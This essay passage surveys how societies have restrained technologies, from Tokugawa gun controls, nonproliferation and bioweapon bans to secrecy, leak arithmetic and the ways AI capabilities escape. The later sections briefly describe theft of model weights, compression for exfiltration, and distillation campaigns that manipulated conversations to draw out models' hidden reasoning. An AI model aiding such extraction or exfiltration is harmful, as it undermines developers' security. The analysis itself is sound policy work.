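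In 1727, a sultan's decree approved a press for books in Turkish and listed as many as ten benefits of printing (Ayalon, *The Arabic Print Revolution*). The press still closed in the 1740s, and printing in Turkish and Arabic began in earnest only in the nineteenth century. Weak demand may explain the delay better than any prohibition. Schwartz, however, objects to asking why the Ottomans were "late" at all, because the question treats Europe as the norm.

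### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

People who believe that a society can give up a technology often cite Japan. Portuguese traders brought matchlocks, guns fired with a burning cord, there in 1543, and Japanese smiths were soon making them by the thousand. Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College, argued in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that the Japanese turned away from guns for more than 200 years after 1637. Kirkus Reviews called this "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock".

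Historians of Japan mostly reject Perrin's account. Enomoto's *Giving Up the Gun?* (2018) collects their evidence that guns remained common, especially among villagers, who used them against boar, deer and other pests. In 1687, villagers in the Matsumoto domain owned more than 1,000 guns, while its samurai owned only 200. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 hunting guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. After a large uprising in 1637–38, one lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, but his successor returned them.

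The Japanese still had guns but largely gave up shooting at one another. Villagers who took guns to a protest fired them as signals, and their lords rarely fired on the protesters. Villages decided which of their members could be trusted with a gun. The government also threatened harsh punishments. Under an ordinance of 1610, if villagers used weapons in a dispute over land or water, everyone in the village would be put to death.

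Perrin's claims about manufacturing are better supported. The newsletter writer lupusyonderboy describes in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* how the shogunate, Japan's military government, ordered gunsmiths in 1607 to move to one town and submit every order for approval. Officials approved almost no orders except the shogun's, and he paid the smiths to stay idle. For most of the 18th century, the shogunate alternated between ordering 35 large guns one year and 250 small ones the next.

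Scholars disagree about whether these controls mattered. Peter Lorge argues that peace simply made guns irrelevant, while Alexander Astroth thinks the shogunate deliberately ended their manufacture and improvement. Both may be right. At least one lord still wanted guns enough to evade the controls. According to Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism, the ruler of Sendai secretly sent craftsmen to learn gunmaking and then set up his own works. But the matchlock remained Japan's main firearm for over three centuries, long after Western armies had replaced it.

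The shogunate could keep the lords short of guns without much risk because it had ended the civil wars and faced no serious foreign threat. By the mid-19th century it saw how far its weapons had fallen behind those of other countries, and it urged the same lords to start making guns. But the gun industry had withered by then, and American warships would soon arrive.

### Nine nuclear states instead of twenty-five

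In 1949 an American intelligence report predicted that the Soviet Union would most likely have a nuclear bomb by mid-1953. The Soviets tested one a few months after the report. Over the next fifteen years, most forecasters came to expect the bomb to spread widely, according to an Asterisk article by Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at Longview Philanthropy. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that every country able to make nuclear weapons had done so. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have the capability by the 1970s.

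Kennedy had seen a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, which named eight countries that might acquire a nuclear bomb by 1973. China, India, Israel and South Africa eventually built one, but Australia, Japan, Sweden and West Germany did not. Pakistan and North Korea, which were not on the list, also built one.

Nine states had nuclear weapons at the start of 2026, according to SIPRI's *World nuclear forces* (2026). South Africa built six warheads and then dismantled them. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their soil. The Carnegie Endowment lists 22 countries that have abandoned nuclear weapons or programmes since the 1960s, although some of these programmes never got beyond planning.

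Nuclear nonproliferation has been a striking success, but limits on the size of arsenals achieved much less. The United States and the Soviet Union still had 57,000 warheads between them when the Cold War ended, and the nine nuclear states have about 12,187 today.

### Did controls do it, or did states choose?

One explanation is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the controls that grew up around it. Under the treaty, which took effect in 1970, states that had already tested nuclear weapons agreed not to share them. The other members agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Robichaud compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, because it signalled an intention without blocking much. After India tested a device in 1974, the exporting countries listed equipment they would sell only under inspection, and began to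 coordinate sales through what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, thinks the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has worked better than its early critics expected. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, he counts only nine members known or suspected to have done secret nuclear work after joining, and says seven of them stopped well short of a weapon, by choice or under pressure. North Korea weighs against his view, since it joined the treaty, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

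Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former State Department adviser, doubts that controls on technology can explain the result. He studied the gas centrifuge, which most countries now use to enrich uranium. It spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift towards the wall, leaving the gas near the centre slightly richer in the lighter atoms that a bomb needs. Engineers pass the gas through many centrifuges in turn until it is rich enough.

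Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, studied centrifuge development in twenty countries and formerly secret American and British studies. He concluded that nearly any state could build a basic 1960s-type centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled parts. According to Jenkins's summary, thirteen of the twenty countries had built enrichment facilities without outside help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), drawing on the same research, reports that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. Small secret plants are also very hard to detect.

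According to Kemp, ordinary manufacturing became good enough to make centrifuges in the 1970s and 1980s. The remaining difficulty is running a research programme competently, which Libya and possibly Iraq failed to do. In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, he adds that most countries with centrifuges have not built a bomb and seem content to have the option. He wants governments to spend less effort on restricting technology and more on addressing the fears and ambitions that make states want nuclear weapons.

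Kemp's evidence suggests that controls alone did not keep the number of nuclear-armed states at nine. Japan, West Germany and Sweden had excellent engineers, and no export rule would have stopped them for long. Kemp accepts the more modest claim that controls make building nuclear weapons slower and harder, and the evidence against that claim is weaker.

The countries that most wanted a bomb were also not always able to build centrifuges alone. Pakistan started from designs taken from a European consortium, and the network run by its engineer A. Q. Khan later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Export controls matter most for states that need this kind of help. A delay of several years gives sanctions time to hurt, or a government time to change its mind, as Libya's did in 2003.

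Robichaud's explanation combines the two. Inspections, sanctions and the threat of force made a bomb harder and riskier to build, while American and Soviet protection made one less useful to their allies. Most governments weighed the risks against the benefits and decided not to build one. Over time the treaty also helped make that choice normal. This account seems the most convincing, and it means that "supply" and "demand" are partly the same thing, because whether a government wants a bomb depends partly on how hard and risky it would be to build.

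It also differs from Suleyman and Bhaskar's explanation. The bomb is still expensive, but many more countries could afford one than have tried to build one. Fear of mutual destruction may explain why nuclear states have not fought a nuclear war, but it doesn't explain why other states lack the bomb. If anything, it gives a threatened government a reason to want one.

Restraint that depends on choice can weaken when circumstances change. The NPT's review conference in May 2026 deadlocked over Iran, after failures in 2015 and 2022 (Goodman, 2026, *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*). Tytti Erasto of SIPRI told DW that nuclear policy in Finland and Sweden has changed drastically since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. In November, after the American and Israeli attack on their country, Iranian politicians discussed leaving the treaty (Euronews, 2026, *Iran MPs debate possible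 shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*). Bombing a centrifuge plant limits a country's ability to enrich uranium, but it may also convince the survivors that they need a deterrent.

### The ban on biological weapons

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. The biologist Matthew Meselson, who advised the government, had argued that a country with nuclear weapons gained little from germ weapons and would lose a great deal by showing poorer countries a cheap way to kill on the same scale. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. It forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. Nearly 190 states have joined, but the convention has no inspectors to check that they comply.

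The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its programme. Much of the work took place in an ostensibly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, and the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

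The Soviet Union, a founding member, broke the treaty for most of its first two decades. Its leaders evidently cared enough about the taboo to hide the violations, but they continued them. Elsewhere, the ban probably held because most armed forces didn't much want these weapons, which act slowly, are hard to aim and can infect the attacker's own side.

### From Asilomar to mirror life

Scientists have sometimes restrained themselves before any government told them to. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried, for example, that someone might give common bacteria resistance to antibiotics. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume,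 with stricter laboratory containment for riskier experiments, but that the most dangerous experiments should wait. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed rules in 1976 and relaxed them as the work proved safer than many had feared.

As far as anyone knows, researchers kept to the pause. But it lasted only about seven months, few laboratories could do the experiments, and everyone expected to resume them. Asilomar is therefore a good precedent for pausing research to write safety rules, but not for giving up a line of research. The organisers also left biological weapons off the agenda while Soviet scientists were beginning to use the same techniques to develop them.

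Human cloning has been off limits for longer. After Scottish scientists announced Dolly the sheep in 1997, many countries banned cloning a child, and in 2005 the United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning. Nobody has produced a confirmed human clone. But Dolly was the only lamb to result from 277 attempts, and few parents would accept those odds. Companies do clone pets and livestock, so the technique has spread even though people have refrained from using it on humans.

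The restraint on editing human embryos has already failed once. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the safety questions had been resolved. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. A third child followed. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and no one else is known to have repeated the experiment. But demand may grow if editing becomes safer. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million for research on embryo editing.

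Mirror bacteria are the most recent case, and nobody has made one yet. Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, and living things consistently use one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Kate Adamala and 37 colleagues warned in *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* (*Science*, 2024) that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise such an organism, and that the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack it. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence shows that the danger is not real, and that funders refuse to support attempts.

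Some of the authors had been working towards mirror cells themselves and were giving up that research. The group thought a mirror cell was at least a decade away. Scientists discussed the question again in 2025 at a meeting marking fifty years since Asilomar, then at conferences in Paris and Manchester. They have found it easier to agree that nobody should build a mirror bacterium than to decide which earlier steps to forbid. Mirror-image molecules could make long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror ribosome, the machinery that assembles proteins, would make these molecules easier to produce but would also bring a complete mirror cell closer.

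### What did the work

| What people held back | Who held it back | How long it lasted | What did most of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making and improving guns in Japan, though not owning them | The shogunate | About 1607 to the mid-19th century, with some cheating | Weak demand in peacetime; a few gunsmiths whom officials could supervise |
| The spread of nuclear weapons to more states | The superpowers, exporting countries and the states that abstained | Since the 1960s, with several exceptions | Weak demand among protected allies; scarce bomb material; large facilities that inspectors can often find; law and taboo |
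| Biological weapons | Members of the 1972 convention | Since the 1970s, but the Soviet Union cheated until about 1992 | Weak military demand; taboo; law without inspections |
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | The scientists, then their funders | About seven months, followed by years of safety rules | Few capable laboratories; agreement among colleagues |
| The birth of cloned children | Governments and doctors | Since 1997 | Weak demand; a high failure rate; taboo and law |
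| The birth of children from edited embryos | Scientific bodies and governments | Broken in 2018 | Taboo and law; doubts about safety |
| Mirror bacteria | Researchers and some funders | Since 2024 | Technical difficulty; weak demand; few capable laboratories |

Scarce materials and visible facilities were important in holding back nuclear weapons, but mattered little in most of the other cases. Weak demand was a factor far more often, sometimes because the technology was expensive and difficult, and sometimes because people had a safer or cheaper way to get what they wanted. The strong desire of companies and governments for more capable AI is therefore a bigger obstacle to restraint than the failed bans that Suleyman and Bhaskar describe.

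Laws and taboos worked best when few people had a strong reason to break them. The Soviet government had such a reason, as did He Jiankui, who wanted to be first. His experiment harmed at most three families, so the restraint could fail once and still be worth having, but a single release of a mirror bacterium might be irreversible.

### The technologies nobody built

Successes in containing technologies are harder to count than failures, because technologies nobody built leave few traces. A technology that people abandon early may leave only a memo in an archive, while one that spreads leaves factories, users and histories.

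Suppose people thought of 100 dangerous technologies, quietly dropped 60 and built 40, of which 38 spread widely. A historian who looked only at the 40 would conclude that containment fails 95 per cent of the time, even though only 38 of the original 100 spread. These numbers are invented. Suleyman and Bhaskar's claim that containment almost never works depends on the real numbers, which nobody knows.

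Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, argues in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that technological restraint has been more common than people assume, even for technologies that looked strategically valuable. But an abandoned project is evidence of deliberate restraint only if people could have continued and had a good reason to. Many weapons projects ended because they cost too much or didn't work.

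Secrecy can bias the record in the other direction. Until 1989, most outsiders would have counted the Biological Weapons Convention as a much greater success than it was. Some restraints that look intact today may also have failed in secret.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, tries to avoid the problem of weak demand by looking for technologies that people had strong reasons to want. Her list in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022) includes nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and much medical research. Nuclear power and modified crops grew more slowly in some countries, but both are widespread, so neither is an example of successful prohibition.

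Grace's most telling example is vaccines against strep A. She writes that American regulators barred human trials of them from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The ban may have led to many deaths. It lasted partly because a vaccine is of little use to its maker without a regulator's approval.

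## Whether copyable information stays secret

American regulators could hold back vaccines against strep A because manufacturers had to run trials openly and get approval before selling a vaccine. Information is harder to contain than almost any object because people can remember a formula or copy a file without anyone's approval.

Copying a document is harder to notice than stealing a warhead, because the original stays where it was, so the owner may not find out for years. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, while working at Los Alamos. He confessed in January 1950, five months after the Soviet Union tested a bomb of much the same design.

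Copying also takes little time or money, however much the original cost to make. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around 1 terabyte. A one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer that in a little over two hours.

People who want to give up dangerous information can't prove that they have done so. When South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons, inspectors could compare how much enriched uranium it had produced with how much it still had. They couldn't account for copies of a file this way. Barnett points out that ordinary training spreads an AI model across many chips and saves it repeatedly, so many copies exist before the model is finished. Even a tamper-proof log of the training wouldn't prove that no copy remained, because someone could recover the weights from physical traces such as a chip's power use, and this would be easier for the developer than for any outsider.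 Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

People can also benefit from learning that a technology works, even if they never see the information needed to build it. The Manhattan Project spent about $2 billion finding out whether an atomic bomb would work. After the bombing of Hiroshima, every other government knew that it did, without having to pay to find out.

### Data, ideas and attention

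Bostrom's "Information Hazards" (2011) gives names to these problems. An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread of true information, because the information causes harm or helps someone to cause it. Bostrom sorts such hazards partly by what gets passed on:

- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a bomb or the genetic sequence of a deadly virus.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. Knowing that a fission bomb is possible is an example.
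- An attention hazard comes from pointing at something already known. There are countless ways to do harm, and an attacker who learns which ones worry the experts has less searching to do.

Bostrom also lists other hazards, such as bad examples that others imitate, but these three matter most for containment. Secrecy works best for data. It can do little to contain an idea once someone has demonstrated it, and it can worsen an attention hazard, because an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the secret is valuable.

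Public warnings about a dangerous technology can draw attention to it, and so can sudden silence. In a 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote that his group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easily people could make them. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

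### The arithmetic of leaks

A simple model shows why a secret is harder to keep when more people know it. Suppose each holder has a probability *p* of leaking it in any year, independently of the others. The probability that one holder keeps quiet for a year is 1 − *p*, so the probability that all *n* holders keep quiet for *t* years is (1 − *p*)^(*nt*).

If *p* is 0.1 per cent, each person is very reliable and would on average take a thousand years to leak. The group is much less reliable:

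| Holders | Secret survives 1 year | 10 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 90% | 74% |
| 100 | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 37% | under 0.01% | practically never |

Halving the number of holders protects a secret as much as halving each holder's chance of leaking it, and it is usually easier. This is the reasoning behind "need to know" rules.

The assumption that people who hold a secret leak it independently of each other is weak, because they share computers, employers and a political climate. A single break-in can expose a secret that a thousand loyal people were keeping, and a scandal can make many of them want to talk at once.

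Shared conditions can also make secrets last much longer than the table suggests. If half of all organisations never leak, and in the other half each person who holds a secret has a 0.2 per cent chance of leaking it each year, the average is still 0.1 per cent. But with 1,000 holders per secret, about half of the secrets survive ten years, instead of fewer than one in 10,000. Anyone who doesn't know which kind of organisation holds a secret should be much less certain that it will leak than the simple formula implies.

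In a 2016 paper in *PLOS ONE*, the physicist David Robert Grimes estimated *p* from real conspiracies that came to light, including the Tuskegee syphilis study and the mass surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed. Using assumptions chosen to favour the conspirators, he arrived at about four in a million per person per year. At that rate, 1,000 people would have a 96 per cent chance of keeping a secret for a decade. His figure is probably too low, because for the surveillance case he counted roughly the whole staff of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, and most of them may have known nothing worth leaking.

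The formula also leaves out people who were never told the secret and work it out for themselves. Loyalty is no protection against them.

### Secrets that lasted

Some large groups have kept secrets for decades. Roughly 9,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, at its peak, and the public didn't learn what they had done until the 1970s. If each of 9,000 people had about a three-in-a-million chance of leaking each year, they would have an even chance of keeping a secret for 29 years. That rate is close to Grimes's estimate. But John Cairncross, who worked at Bletchley, passed decrypted German messages to Moscow during the war.

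A secret can therefore last a long time with the public after a rival has it.

| Secret | First holders | Who else got it | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's reading of Enigma messages | British codebreakers and their allies, from 1940 | Soviet intelligence, through Cairncross, by 1943 | 1974 |
| How a hydrogen bomb works | American weapons scientists, 1951 | Soviet scientists, about 1954, by their own work | 1979 |
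| Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely | British signals intelligence, 1970–74 | American academics, 1976–77, by their own work | 1976–77, though Britain's priority only in 1997 |
| Differential cryptanalysis, a method of attacking ciphers | IBM and the NSA, by 1974 | Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, about 1990, by their own work | About 1990 |

Three of these four secrets were lost because other people discovered them independently. The first holders had those three to themselves for about three to sixteen years.

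The secrecy around differential cryptanalysis is the most useful precedent for AI. IBM's engineers discovered the technique while designing the cipher that became the American encryption standard. They strengthened the cipher against it and, after discussions with the NSA, kept the reason for the changes secret. This protected users without revealing the technique to attackers. But the unexplained changes made many cryptographers suspect that the NSA had planted a weakness, and the suspicion lasted until Biham and Shamir published the technique.

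### Bomb designs

Alex Wellerstein's *Restricted Data* (2021) is the main history of American nuclear secrecy. He traces it to scientists who began withholding papers on fission before the government had a bomb project. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then made almost all information about nuclear weapons legally secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even someone with no connection to the government. Lawyers came to call such information "born secret".

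The government had also published a great deal about the project in the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had worked, released days after Hiroshima. Wellerstein explains that the report was partly a secrecy measure, since it told thousands of scientists exactly what they could discuss and, by omission, what they could not. It left out implosion, the technique of squeezing plutonium with explosives.

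In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore began the Nth Country Experiment to test how well this secrecy worked. It asked physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a working nuclear bomb from public sources. David Dobson did most of the work with Robert Selden. When they wanted to test a component, they described the test in writing, and the laboratory's experts told them what the result would have been. They rejected the simpler gun design, partly because it seemed too easy, and chose implosion.

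The work took about three person-years, and the laboratory's experts judged that the design would probably have worked, with an explosion comparable to the one at Hiroshima. Secrecy had protected the official blueprints, but it did not stop two capable people from producing a substitute. They had help that a small country would lack, because someone else supplied their test results. They also never had to obtain plutonium or machine a part.

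In March 1979, the US Department of Energy went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article by Howard Morland explaining the hydrogen bomb. Morland, a freelance journalist with little scientific training, had worked out the bomb's basic principle from public documents, factory visits and interviews. Judge Robert Warren blocked publication, fearing that wrongly allowing it could help to bring about nuclear annihilation.

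The order stayed in force for about six months. During the case, a researcher for the defence found a weapons report with similar details on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where officials had put it by mistake. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the article appeared in November.

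Trying to suppress Morland's article backfired because it confirmed that he was broadly right. Most readers couldn't have checked whether he was, but the government swore in court that the article contained real secrets. The direct damage was probably small, because the Soviet Union, Britain, China and France already had hydrogen bombs. The government had been keeping the principle behind these weapons from its own citizens and from countries that were still far from building an ordinary atomic bomb.

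### Encryption and bird flu

In the 1990s, the American government used export controls to try to contain encryption methods that were already public. It treated strong encryption software as a munition and generally let companies export only weak versions, often with 40-bit keys. Such a key has about a trillion possible values, and by 1995 a French student with borrowed computers could find the right one in eight days.

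Kapoor and Narayanan recall in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the US government opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software. The programmer was Phil Zimmermann, who wrote PGP. His supporters published PGP's source code as a book, because the export rules didn't cover print, and volunteers abroad scanned it back into a computer. Protesters also printed RSA, a widely used encryption algorithm, on T-shirts. Court rulings and executive action then loosened the export controls, mostly by 2000.

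The policy was hopeless as an attempt at secrecy, and it made encryption a popular cause. But it did affect ordinary products. For most of the decade, people outside North America who used a standard web browser got weak encryption, because most people accept whatever their software comes with. Some of the harm long outlasted the policy. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys, and that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them.

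The dispute over bird flu was about new methods. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, produced versions of the H5N1 virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. In December an American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work.

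The journals were willing to consider publishing redacted versions if scientists with a good reason could still get the full papers, but nobody could devise a way to arrange that. Officials would have had to decide which of the world's flu researchers to trust, and export and freedom-of-information laws were also obstacles. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised papers and reversed its position, supporting full publication unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both had been published in full by late June.

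The restriction therefore held back the data for about six months, but the idea was already public because Fouchier had described his result at a conference in September 2011. The two technical papers then made front pages around the world because of the dispute, which also led to a voluntary pause in such experiments that began in January 2012 and lasted a year.

In each of the last three disputes, officials acted after the idea had become public. IBM's engineers had the advantage that outsiders didn't know there was anything to look for.

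### How an AI capability gets out

A company can lose exclusive access to an AI model's capability in four ways. It can publish the weights or methods, or someone can steal them. A competitor can imitate the model by training on its answers, or another developer can reach the same capability independently.

The best-known leak of model weights involved LLaMA, a language model Meta announced in February 2023. Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied, and about a week after the announcement, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta had given the weights to many people, so keeping them secret depended on the least careful recipient, as the leak formula would suggest. Meta asked websites to remove copies but couldn't remove those on people's own computers. Within days of the leak, a programmer had a version running on a laptop. In July, Meta published the weights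 of the next version itself.

Companies have since guarded their best weights more closely. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it began to limit how fast data could leave its systems, so that a file as large as a model would take a long time to steal. It said that these protections were not designed to stop the most sophisticated attackers, such as state-backed programmes. A thief can also compress the file before sending it out, which is the subject of *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, a 2026 paper by Davis Brown and colleagues that Barnett cites.

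AI companies have secrets worth stealing besides model weights. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of taking trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. He had pasted the material into a note-taking app and saved it as PDFs, which helped him avoid detection.

### Imitation on an industrial scale

Most of what American companies reported in 2026 was imitation, which doesn't require a break-in. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of extracting the abilities of its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

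Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers. These services spread requests over large networks of accounts and replace any account that gets banned. One ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the extraction requests with those of ordinary customers. A single request usually looked harmless, but Anthropic found the campaigns by noticing tens of thousands of similar requests aimed at the same narrow skill. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

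The distillation campaigns grew after Anthropic exposed them. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that the company next accused operators linked to Alibaba of generating 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. A later news report carried by the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd puts the number at more than 151 million for May to July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that one distillation case involved its most restricted class of models, Fable and Mythos.

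Developers can make a model harder to imitate by hiding its reasoning steps, because a student model learns more from them than from the answer alone. Attackers now go after those steps. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation, first seen in July 2026, whose operators manipulated their conversations with the models to draw out the hidden reasoning, without breaking any encryption or getting into a database.

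American officials back the companies' account. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six developers and called distillation the core of the developers' strategy. Tian Feng, a former head of research at the Chinese company SenseTime's institute, rejects the charge. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote him as saying that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic wants to "kick away the ladder".

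Tian is right that the method is common, and Anthropic agrees that it is often legitimate. The accusers also have a commercial interest in claiming that their rivals copy them. But the details about accounts, resellers and timing make it hard to believe that nothing happened. It is less clear how much the Chinese developers gained, because the number of exchanges measures their effort rather than how much their models learned. Since 1,000 well-chosen examples have sometimes been enough to train a strong student model, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges may have taught its models more than their share of the total suggests. A small campaign would also be much harder to detect.

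A company can't close this route completely while it has customers. It sells the model's answers, and the answers are what the imitator needs.

### When nobody has to steal anything

Independent discovery is even harder to prevent, because it may take very little equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites Barnett's analysis of the new algorithms behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these algorithms with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 AI chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

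Some discoveries do need large experiments. Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so researchers have to test the promising ones on bigger and more visible clusters. The number of people who could do the work is also limited. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate.

Scher considers how to enforce a future ban on dangerous AI research, where leaks would help containment. A project that broke a treaty would have to stay secret. If it employed 1,000 people, any of them could inform on it, and governments can make that more likely. Scher suggests protected channels, asylum for informers' families, and rewards like those of the American financial regulator, which has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. But leaks aren't guaranteed. The Soviet biological weapons programme had a huge staff, yet its true size stayed hidden until Pasechnik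 defected.

### A weakness disclosed, a method withheld

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers had found them in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and are not publishing their methods or saying exactly when they found the weaknesses.

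They have published such work before. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on HAWK, a newer digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use. The December findings concern cryptography now in use, though the companies see no immediate threat to the public.

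In Bostrom's terms, the companies withheld the data and released the idea. They had a good reason to release it, because organisations won't hurry to replace their cryptography unless they are told that something is wrong. The replacement is post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and is designed to resist future quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own switch forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. But by making the announcement, the companies also told every capable laboratory that an AI model can find such weaknesses.

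Security advice can also narrow the search for a secret weakness. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) quotes the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who, after receiving a briefing, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk. These two methods protect most secure web traffic and online banking. In *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, Wang (2026) goes further. From the older algorithms the NSA still accepts as a stopgap, he infers that the problem lies in elliptic curves with 256-bit keys, and he suspects that the NSA has known about it for years. This is one person's speculation, but it shows how official advice about which algorithms are safe can help outsiders guess where a weakness lies.

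How long the methods stay secret depends mostly on how soon outsiders discover them independently. If 200 people knew the methods and each had a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of leaking them, there would be a 90 per cent chance of no leak in six months. But two laboratories found weaknesses independently within a short time, which suggests that a third could do the same. The companies acknowledge this, noting that "American labs are not the only research labs".

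The US government has responded with more containment. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reports that the agency may require security clearances for sensitive cryptographic research and limit how commercial AI users can search for weaknesses. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, writes that the NSA has already made the laboratories stop some of this work. He thinks a halt is unwise and won't succeed, and that the lack of detail has caused an expensive panic. He proposes briefing independent cryptographers and letting them speak publicly. That might spare the new standards the suspicion that followed IBM's unexplained changes in the 1970s, although each person briefed could also leak the information.

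Even if the secret holds until everyone has switched to new cryptography, the switch protects only the messages people send afterward. Intelligence agencies and criminals may already have recorded older encrypted traffic, and nobody can take those copies back if the old encryption proves breakable.

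## Whether materials, machines and skill can be controlled when knowledge cannot

To use most dangerous information, people also need materials, machines and skill. Someone who has a bomb design, for example, still needs plutonium or enriched uranium, the right machines, and people who can work with both. There are exceptions, such as a recording of encrypted messages, which becomes useful as soon as someone can break the encryption. But when a technology requires more than information, governments may be able to control it by controlling the other things it requires. This is the main reply to the argument that containment must fail because information always escapes.

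Skill is a less obvious target for control than materials or machines, because governments can't lock it up or count it at a border. But people also can't copy it onto a memory stick, as they can with written information.

### Could people uninvent the bomb?

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and that written instructions don't convey. Most people can ride a bicycle, for example, but few could write instructions that would let a beginner ride one. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that nuclear weapons design depends on tacit knowledge. If the designers stopped working and trained no successors, their skill would be lost when they died, and anyone who wanted the bomb later would partly have to reinvent it. Ward Wilson's remark that nobody disinvents any technology is therefore not quite right,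 although MacKenzie and Spinardi call their claim "qualified".

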